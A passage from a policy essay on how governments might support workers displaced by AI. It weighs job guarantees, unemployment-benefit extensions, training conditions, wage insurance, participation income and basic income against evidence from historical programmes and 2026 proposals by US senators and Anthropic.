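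The main version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, firms in the example would automate 61 per cent of jobs, which is still too many, but by a smaller margin. The result reverses if displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs, since layoffs would then increase demand and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers in past waves of displacement had large and lasting earnings losses. They expect the trap to show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and accept that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale.

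### Steering technology towards people

Governments could try to influence what kind of AI developers build, through tools such as research grants, public purchasing and taxes, instead of limiting how much firms use AI. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that an innovation is better for workers if it makes labour more useful, if the workers who gain are relatively poor, and if labour accounts for a large share of the cost of the goods involved.

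A tool that makes workers more productive can still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose AI lets each of 100 repair technicians do twice as many repairs, and lower prices increase demand for repairs by half. Employers then need only 75 technicians. This is one reason *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) classes only one of its five types of technological change as unambiguously good for workers, the type that creates new tasks requiring human expertise. Few people can predict which inventions will do that. The same general-purpose model may help a clerk this year and replace her the next, so a government that subsidises a tool to assist workers could end up paying to replace them.

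Steering also has a limit in Korinek and Stiglitz's (2026) own theory. As technology lowers the value of labour, the benefit of steering first rises and then falls, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. A technology that raises wages by 10 per cent is worth £2 an hour to someone earning £20, but only 20p to someone whose work has fallen in value to £2. As labour loses value, steering would aim less at making it productive and more at improving people's lives directly. Steering matters more where the safety net works badly, so a country with good income support has less reason to distort its technology.

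### Public jobs

If private employers stop hiring people, the state can still hire them. In October 2026 members of the US Congress reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee, under which the government would offer a job to anyone who wanted one. The resolution states an aim, and Congress would have to pass further laws to create and fund the jobs. Unlike the Works Progress Administration, which had a fixed budget and turned people away, a job guarantee would have to grow with the number of applicants.

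The cost would not be prohibitive at present. If the jobs paid $15 an hour, or about $30,000 a year, and wages made up the same share of total costs as in the WPA, each job would cost about $43,000. In November 2026 about 12.4 million Americans had no job and wanted one, whether or not they counted as unemployed. Employing all of them would cost about $540 billion a year, a little under 2 per cent of GDP, before any saving on benefits. Many of them would not apply, but people in worse private jobs might.

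Finding useful work for displaced workers would be harder. Beveridge did not want employment for its own sake, and an AI that could replace an office clerk could also do much of the clerical work in a public programme. The state would have to concentrate on work that AI and robots did badly, or that people valued because a person did it, such as keeping lonely people company. Not everyone is suited to that work, and the people it serves have an interest in who does it.

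Public jobs can still have lasting benefits for the people who hold them. Anna Aizer and colleagues studied the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects in the 1930s. Taking part added about a year to their lives and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent, although it had no short-run effect on wages or employment. Evaluations that follow people for only two or three years, as most do, would miss these gains.

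The Gulf states are a more recent example of very large-scale public employment. In 2001 most of them employed over 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, report that public employees in Arab countries are happier than private ones, and attribute this to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads. But many young citizens stayed unemployed while they waited for a public job. After oil prices fell, governments struggled to move people into private work, and when they cut subsidies, they often repressed protests. People who depend on the state for jobs have little bargaining power if the state changes its policy.

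### Would an income be enough?

If none of these measures maintained employment, a rich country might still be able to pay everyone an adequate income. But Beveridge's fourth and most important reason for Assumption C was that income alone is too little for human happiness.

Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed research on people without paid work and on people who do not need it. Much of this research supports Beveridge. Studies of mass layoffs and factory closures show that losing a job lowers life satisfaction and damages mental health by more than the lost income can explain, and the harm grows as unemployment continues. In Denmark, which has a strong welfare state, workers who lost their jobs in plant closures had a death rate 79 per cent higher that year and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. In American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery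 winners kept working.

Money still matters a great deal to the wellbeing of unemployed people. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that unemployment hurts because a job also provides a timetable, social contact, status, activity and a shared purpose. Her critic David Fryer put more weight on poverty, which stops people from planning their lives. An Australian study of unemployed people tested both explanations and found that financial strain predicted distress best, though status, structure and purpose also mattered. Another study found that plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Europe's stronger safety nets may explain the difference, although attitudes to work also differ.

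Retired people are the main difficulty for Beveridge's view. They don't work either, yet in one study about 70 per cent went through retirement with little change in wellbeing, and most of the others recovered from an initial decline or became happier. Those who do badly mostly had to retire because of illness, dismissal or family duties, and they fare more like the unemployed. The wellbeing of mothers at home also depends more on whether they wanted a job than on not having one. The harm may therefore come more from having no choice, or from the shame of not working, than from the absence of work.

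The best evidence for the role of shame comes from people who go straight from unemployment into retirement. In Germany, their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when unemployed people passed the early retirement age, again without a significant rise in state payments or social activity. These people were no longer expected to work, but they could also stop looking for jobs, which may account for part of the improvement.

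These findings are less reassuring about a 25-year-old. Retired people can usually look back on a career, and those who choose when to stop tend to be healthier and better off to begin with. Retirement also seems to speed up the decline of memory and other mental abilities. Some of what a job provides can be found elsewhere, and older people benefit from as little as one or two hours of volunteering a week, but nobody knows whether that would be enough for someone who had never had a career.

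Mass unemployment might reduce the shame of being out of work. A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or many people in their region are also unemployed. But job loss raises mortality more where local unemployment is high. People who wanted jobs would also still be unable to get them, so they would have no more choice about whether to work. And if AI displaced only a minority of workers, most people would still work and would probably still expect others to.

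Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would be valuable but far from sufficient. They infer this from other groups, because their review excluded basic income trials. Beveridge's own explanation was closer to the argument about stigma than his fourth reason suggests. He thought unemployment was a catastrophe because it showed a man that nobody wanted him, and he said that Americans in wartime had gained "the sense of being valued". He also hoped that people who had all the material goods they wanted would then ask for more leisure for study, travel and "the pleasures of the mind".

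If Beveridge was right about the cause, his training condition could help or harm the people it covered. A course can provide a timetable, company and a purpose. But compulsory attendance keeps a person officially unemployed and under suspicion, a position the German and other European claimants were happier to leave.

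## What do current proposals for displaced workers ask in return for income support?

The main American proposals of 2026 would offer extra weeks of benefit, or help with the cost of a course, to people who train. None would revive Beveridge's training condition, so people who declined training would keep their ordinary benefit. Most would still require people to look for work, a duty that is also hard to enforce fairly when there are few jobs. All were still proposals at the start of December 2026.

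### Extra weeks for people who retrain

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. Three other Democrats sponsor it, including the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). It would strengthen states' existing unemployment insurance and add payments for people who retrain or who aren't covered by that insurance.

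The U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefit by 2028. Benefit would replace at least 75 per cent of a worker's weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a ceiling of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. In a state with an average wage of $1,300 a week, someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get $750. Someone who had earned $3,000 might get only $867, or 29 per cent of their earnings.

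Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefit could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. Beveridge's budget assumed almost exactly this rate as the normal average. The federal government would pay for the whole extension, whereas states normally pay half.

Claimants would still have to look for work and accept a suitable job under their state's rules. But the draft would bar states from refusing people just because they wanted part-time work, provided they were seeking at least 20 hours a week or half their previous hours, whichever was less. Federal law already stops states from cutting off claimants for attending a state-approved course, so training can take the place of job search.

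The bill would also create "Transition Wages" for people displaced by AI. Blake says these would provide up to 26 more weeks of support during retraining, but also cites a report by the news service Roll Call that support could last up to two years. A separate jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, such as gig workers.

Offering extra weeks for training resembles the Swedish rule of the 1990s, which led people to join programmes mainly to renew their benefit. Wyden's version has a final limit, so nobody could renew benefit indefinitely. But a claimant who could not find a job before benefit ran out would have good reason to join any available course, useful or not.

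Officials would also have to decide which workers had lost their jobs to AI. Federal investigators had the same difficulty under Trade Adjustment Assistance, when they had to decide whether foreign competition had caused a layoff. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) finds that the programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. AI would often be harder to identify as the cause, especially when a firm stopped filling vacancies.

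A government that helps everyone who loses a job doesn't have to decide which jobs were lost to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs "for any reason". The institute gets part of its funding from trade unions, whose members would gain from better benefits. Helping everyone also makes sense while the effects of AI are unclear, because unemployment insurance costs little extra if few people lose their jobs. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who modelled several possible effects of AI on the federal budget, also see particular value in policies that would work in very different scenarios.

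### A training fund with a fixed budget

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a fund that would mainly pay for training. Under the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), workers would not have to prove that AI had cost them their jobs. The Secretary of Labor would use statistics on hiring, wages and exposure to AI to decide which groups to help first. Those groups could include recent graduates, most of whom have no unemployment insurance.

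Some of the money would go into individual training accounts for courses from approved providers. Some would also support degrees and certificates in occupations with strong demand. Students on those courses would pay a third of the cost when they enrolled and another third if they dropped out, or $3,000 each time for a $9,000 course. The penalty for dropping out would discourage people who didn't mean to finish from enrolling, but the first payment would exclude many who had no savings.

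Warner's bill includes wage insurance and unemployment benefits only as possible pilot projects. People in training might get help with housing, childcare or transport, but would have no general right to an income. Spending could not exceed what Congress approved, so if ten times as many people applied and the budget stayed the same, most would have to wait or go without. They would not lose benefit for lacking a place, which is the main advantage of a voluntary scheme over Beveridge's when there are too few places.

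Both senators would raise money from data centres. According to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, each would stop companies from deducting the full cost of a data centre immediately. Wyden would add an excise tax on data centre operators. In an August white paper, the Senate Finance Committee (2026) explains that this tax would fall mainly on new centres and on the largest technology companies. Revenue would therefore depend on how much companies were building, but claims for income support could peak after construction had slowed, because they would depend on how quickly employers adopted AI. To cover that gap, the government would need to save some of the early revenue or borrow later.

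Politics affects these choices. Warner, whose bill explicitly avoids a tax on AI use, represents the state with the world's largest concentration of data centres and was up for re-election in November. NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counts roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to AI and describes a party eager to win voters' trust on it. Wyden's bill had little prospect of passing when he published it, because Republicans controlled the Senate.

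### An AI company's plan

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a framework in June that matches the response to the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026). At about 5 per cent unemployment, the company suggests wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts that would give every American a share in economic growth. At about 10 per cent, unemployment insurance would automatically last longer in every state. People who had exhausted it, and new workers who could not find a job "after some period of documented search", would receive monthly payments for basic needs. Those who chose to work in fields with shortages, such as healthcare or childcare, would get more.

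In the third tier, unemployment would exceed historical peaks and the state would replace lost income for much of the workforce. Benefits would gradually move towards the same level for everyone, because basing them on old wages becomes harder to justify after several years. Anthropic lists basic income and new taxes, including levies on AI use, as possibilities, but does not yet recommend any.

The thresholds leave a wide gap. American unemployment reached 14.8 per cent in April 2020 and about 25 per cent in 1933, and Anthropic does not say which peak it means. A country with 13 per cent unemployment for five years might remain in the second tier, which is designed for a recession. But Anthropic also suggests watching wages, participation and labour's share of income, which could justify moving to the third tier sooner.

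Anthropic sells the technology that might displace these workers. It would benefit if a credible safety net made the public more willing to accept AI, and it would pay some of the taxes that it leaves for the third tier. But it says it is willing to pay its fair share, and it would support rules that slowed displacement in the second tier if they applied to all firms.

Other American plans combine similar elements. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, would create a national minimum unemployment benefit that expands automatically when layoffs rise sharply. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the scale of job losses does not justify delay.

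### British and European approaches

Britain already ends contributory Jobseeker's Allowance after six months at most, close to the point where Beveridge's unconditional period would end. After that, people can claim only means-tested Universal Credit. Anyone with more than £16,000 in savings generally gets nothing, and a partner's earnings can also rule out a claim. A displaced professional could therefore have no unemployment benefit after six months, even while looking for work every day.

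In March 2025 the British government proposed replacing this allowance, and a similar benefit for people with health problems, with a single benefit called "Unemployment Insurance". It would pay about £138 a week, roughly 50% more than Jobseeker's Allowance, but would still be time-limited. The proposal would give people more help in the first months of unemployment but do little for those who stayed unemployed for years.

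The European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps workers after large redundancies, and since 2021 it has also covered jobs lost to automation. A government can usually apply after at least 200 redundancies. Most of the money must go on training, advice and other active help, with allowances capped at 35 per cent of a package. The fund has an annual ceiling, so it would not grow with a general wave of job losses. It also suits large layoffs better than a gradual stop to hiring.

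The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez has proposed that American unions run a form of "Solidarity Insurance". Unions already manage most unemployment insurance funds in Sweden, Denmark and Finland, with state subsidies. Union officials know which employers in a trade are hiring, and members who pay for false claims have reason to discourage them. But if AI displaced much of an occupation at once, its fund would lose contributors while claims multiplied. After Sweden raised fees in 2007 and made them depend more on unemployment among each fund's members, hundreds of thousands of people left the funds within two years. The state would probably have to cover very large losses.

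| Proposal | Who qualifies | How long support lasts | What recipients must do | Who pays | If claims rose tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's bill | Insured workers, with a separate allowance for others | 26 weeks, or 52 at 8.5% unemployment; more during retraining | Look for work or attend approved training | Employers and the federal government; a separate bill taxes data centres | Benefit spending would rise automatically, but training places might run out |
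| Warner's bill | Mainly people facing job loss or poor hiring prospects | Length of the course | Enrol, and on some courses pay part of the cost | Federal fund linked to AI infrastructure | Spending would stay within the budget and applicants would wait |
| Anthropic's framework | Unemployed people, later including many underemployed people | Longer as unemployment rises | Document a job search for some payments; shortage work is optional | Undecided for the highest tier | Benefit would last longer and move towards a common level |
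| British Unemployment Insurance | People with enough contributions | Fixed limit, then means-tested benefit | Look for work unless health prevents it | National Insurance | Costs would move to means-tested benefit after the limit |

Paying 2 million Americans $500 a week would cost $52 billion a year. Paying 20 million, about as many as claimed benefits in the worst weeks of 2020, would cost $520 billion. The federal government could borrow that much for a time, but it could not expand the number of good courses or suitable vacancies tenfold as quickly. Benefits that require the least of claimants would therefore work best if claims rose suddenly.

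### Automatic triggers

A trigger changes the rules when a statistic passes a set level, so claimants do not have to wait for legislation. The United States has had one since 1970, but Anthropic notes that it can take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions.

The existing trigger also works badly when unemployment stays high. One version, which states may adopt, provides extra weeks if unemployment is at least 6.5 per cent and at least a tenth higher than in either of the two previous years. If unemployment jumped from 4 to 9 per cent and stayed there, a state would qualify for the first two years, while the comparison still included the year at 4 per cent. In the third year, it would need a rate of 9.9 per cent, so extended benefit would stop even though work was no easier to find. Congress temporarily allowed a three-year comparison after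 the 2008 crisis. If AI permanently reduced demand for labour, the trigger would have to depend on the level of unemployment alone.

Extending benefit does not by itself relax its conditions. Under current federal law, people on extended benefit must search more systematically than other claimants. Unless they have good prospects in their usual work, they must take any job they can do that pays more than their benefit and at least the minimum wage. The conditions therefore become stricter when jobs are scarce. Beveridge's plan, by contrast, would have let the Minister lengthen the unconditional period in a depression.

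The case for relaxing the rules is stronger in a slump, because employers can still fill their few vacancies if some people search less. The economists Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez use this argument to support more generous insurance when jobs are scarce. The argument is weaker if employers create more jobs when they have more applicants. Anthropic cites evidence suggesting that extended benefits did little to discourage job search after 2008 or during the pandemic.

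A trigger reduces how often officials have to distinguish genuine claims from false ones, but it cannot make that distinction itself. The cost rises with unemployment and should fall if the economy recovers, though an extension to 52 weeks would still leave many people without support in a long slump. By the formula used earlier, if the average spell of unemployment were a year, 37 per cent of claimants would still be unemployed after 52 weeks.

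The unemployment rate is also a poor guide to long-term unemployment, which was high in the United States in November 2026 even though the overall rate was less than half Wyden's 8.5 per cent. A trigger based on the number of jobseekers per vacancy, or on how many claimants exhausted their benefit, would more closely measure the difficulty Beveridge described. Claimants exhaust their benefit only after months of unemployment, so a government would also need a faster measure.

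### American work rules that relax when unemployment is high

Some of the strictest American programmes have the clearest exemptions for when jobs are scarce. The food assistance programme SNAP generally limits adults without disabilities to three months of help in three years unless they work, train or volunteer for about 80 hours a month. In July 2025 Congress raised the upper age for this rule from 54 to 64 and extended it to parents whose youngest child is at least 14.

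The same law set a similar requirement for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. States normally have to introduce it by January 2027. The requirement applies to most adults who qualified through the programme's expansion after 2010, with exemptions for groups such as parents of younger children. Those affected must complete 80 hours a month of work, training, study or community service. Looking for a job independently does not count, so someone who loses a job and spends every day applying for others could lose health insurance as well. The economist Edwards (2026) proposes enrolling people in Medicaid when they claim unemployment benefit.

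A state can ask to suspend the Medicaid rule in a county where unemployment reaches 8 per cent or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower. With national unemployment at 4 per cent, the threshold is 6 per cent. For SNAP, the 2025 law generally restricts waivers to places where unemployment exceeds 10 per cent. Before that law, states could also get a waiver by showing that an area had too few jobs.

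If unemployment were 9 per cent everywhere, states could seek to suspend the Medicaid rule in every county, but most could not suspend the SNAP rule anywhere. In the same conditions, Wyden's bill would provide a full year of unemployment benefit. A displaced worker could therefore qualify for emergency support but lose food assistance for not working. Local thresholds are also less suited to job losses from AI, which may remove jobs from an occupation without causing high unemployment in any one county.

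Arkansas's experience suggests that such rules can cut off support for many people who have done nothing wrong. When the state introduced a Medicaid work requirement in 2018, about 18,000 people lost coverage within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found no increase in employment, and estimated that more than 95 per cent of those targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many were unaware of the rule or had trouble reporting their hours. Officials would have far more reports to process if AI caused widespread unemployment.

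### A time limit followed by a lower payment

A fixed limit is easier to administer than a training condition. An official only has to count the weeks, and false claims for insurance benefit end after the same number of weeks as honest ones. The approaching limit also encourages people to find work, if there are jobs. In 1944, the British government defended its 30-week limit by pointing to its simplicity.

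If people then have to pass a means test, the checks return, because a false statement about savings, rent or a partner's earnings can get them more money. A means test also reduces the reward for part-time work, since the state withdraws benefit as earnings rise.

A time limit on benefit saves the state money partly by making unemployed people poorer. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel found that American households cut their spending by about 12 per cent when benefit ran out. In a slump, such cuts also reduce sales and may put other people out of work. Anthropic suggests moving payments gradually towards a common level, which would avoid such a sudden loss. If everyone could keep that payment without a means test, it would resemble Beveridge's indefinite flat-rate benefit, but without compulsory training.

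### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. If a worker moved from a job paying $60,000 to one paying $40,000, a scheme covering half the loss would pay $10,000 a year. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) presents it as a way to help lower-income workers return to work quickly.

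*Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) had already proposed the idea when companies were moving office jobs abroad. The plan would have replaced half the lost earnings of long-serving workers, up to $10,000 a year for two years. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) has since estimated the cost of a new form of protection for workers affected by AI.

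The best American evidence on wage insurance comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered it to workers aged 50 and over. They could receive half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The policy appears to have paid for itself through lower unemployment benefit and higher tax receipts.

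A Canadian experiment in the mid-1990s was less encouraging. Researchers offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75 per cent of the difference between their old and new earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer slightly increased full-time employment temporarily, but barely reduced spending on unemployment benefit. Some workers may not have expected a large pay cut, so the offer would have been worth little to them. A German scheme for older workers also had disappointing results.

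False claims for wage insurance are relatively easy to detect because tax records show both the old and new wages, though an employer and worker could agree to under-report pay. The incentive to work is strong because only people with a job receive money, but this means wage insurance does nothing for people who cannot find one. It may also help recipients get jobs at the expense of other workers, which a comparison of workers on either side of an age limit would not reveal.

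Wage insurance would cost little if ten times as many people lost their jobs and few found new ones, because it would help so few of them. Its cost could rise sharply if AI instead pushed most displaced workers into badly paid jobs. Anthropic warns that some of its early measures could worsen a lasting fall in demand for labour by tying income more closely to employment. This seems a greater risk for wage insurance than for unemployment benefit.

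### Voluntary training at a higher rate

A government can also pay trainees more than other unemployed people, as British ministers promised in 1944. Germany pays €150 a month on top of benefit to unemployed people who train for a recognised vocational qualification. Those who don't take the course don't get the extra money, but they keep their benefit.

The supplement rewards attendance without treating refusal as evidence that a person is unwilling to work. It also makes undeclared work harder for people who enrol, while the course lasts. Some will join just for the money, especially if there are few jobs. A government could limit this by paying part of the supplement on completion. That would resemble Warner's penalty for dropping out, but without asking an unemployed person for money in advance.

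When a course was full, someone would have to decide who went first. If providers chose, they would have reason to take the applicants most likely to succeed, as officials did at the trade centres between the wars. Warner's list of priority groups is one remedy, but it includes many people, and local staff would still have to choose among them.

### Participation income

In the 1990s, the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income, a flat payment without a means test for people who contributed to society. Employment and job search would count as contributions, but so would education, caring for children or relatives, and approved voluntary work. People too ill to take part would also qualify.

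This would ease the pressure on training centres and employers, because there are more ways to contribute than there are courses or vacancies. People could also keep the payment when they took a job, so it would discourage work less than a means-tested benefit. Anthropic's higher payments for people who take up shortage work have a similar purpose but reward a much narrower range of contributions. Brown (2026), in *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, reports on a bill that would take a more direct approach by creating paid jobs for about 2 million people.

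The political theorists Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton have argued that a participation income would be very hard to administer. Officials cannot easily tell how many hours someone spends looking after a parent. Interviewing 10 million people for 15 minutes a month would take 20,000 officials, if each spent 125 hours a month on interviews. If officials accepted a signed statement instead, almost anyone could qualify, and the payment would become close to a basic income.

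A participation income would also be expensive, since most employed people would receive it. Atkinson still thought it worthwhile because voters might reject an unconditional payment. The condition might then be loosely enforced and serve mainly to express a principle. Argentina's 2002 work programme suggests a danger in loose enforcement, because enforcement there differed from town to town.

### Basic income

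A basic income would end false claims about unemployment, training and means, because everyone would qualify whatever they did. The state would still have to prevent people from claiming twice or using a stolen identity. People who lost their jobs would already be receiving the payment, so a sudden rise in unemployment would not increase the number of recipients or require new applications.

It would also be by far the most expensive design before tax. Paying 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of national output. Most people with jobs would return some or all of it through higher taxes, so the net cost would be much lower. But those taxes would reduce the reward for working, and the tax base might shrink if AI replaced labour. The payment would also be far less than many insured workers could get under Wyden's bill.

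In an experiment in 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen people on unemployment benefit €560 a month without conditions, and they kept the payment if they found a job. In the first year they worked about as much as the comparison group. In the second they worked about six days more, but by then the government had tightened its rules for other claimants. Removing the conditions at least did not cause a large fall in employment.

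A larger American payment did reduce work slightly. The research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with people who received $50 a month. The $1,000 payment lowered labour force participation by about two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, started the project, and both he and OpenAI helped fund it. Independent economists analysed the results, and the reduction in work would not make it easier for an AI company to promote basic income.

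Neither trial tested a permanent nationwide payment, and neither took place during mass unemployment caused by AI. If there were too few jobs, a small reduction in work would matter less, because someone else could fill any vacancy.

### The case for keeping some conditions

Voters may be more willing to support unemployed people who are visibly doing something in return. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 54 per cent of Americans opposed a basic income of $1,000 a month. Swiss voters rejected a basic income by 77 to 23 per cent in 2016. Opinion might change if many more people feared for their own jobs, but a government designing a benefit could not count on that. A condition may help claimants by keeping a programme politically viable, even if it does little for their employment.

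Conditions can also keep people in touch with employers and officials, as the reporting rule in Washington State did. A short meeting every few months might preserve some of this contact at much less cost than compulsory training, and would let officials notice illness, debt or a useful vacancy. This contact is separate from the threat of losing benefit, and officials can require meetings without also demanding a set number of applications for jobs that don't exist.

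The third argument concerns targeting. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate showed in 1992 that a work requirement can discourage people with other earnings from claiming. Suppose benefit is £200 a week and requires 20 hours' attendance. An unemployed person would lose no wages by attending, but someone earning £15 an hour from undeclared work would lose £300 and would probably not claim. If AI reduced the pay for that work to £8 an hour, the loss would fall to £160, and claiming would become worthwhile.

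A requirement to attend would become less effective at targeting benefit as wages fell, and more expensive as the number of claimants grew. It would also exclude carers and people in poor health unless officials granted and checked exemptions. Of the reasons for imposing conditions, public consent depends least on the number of vacancies. A regular meeting or a voluntary course may be enough to secure it, but nobody has tested how weak a condition voters would accept during a long period of mass unemployment.
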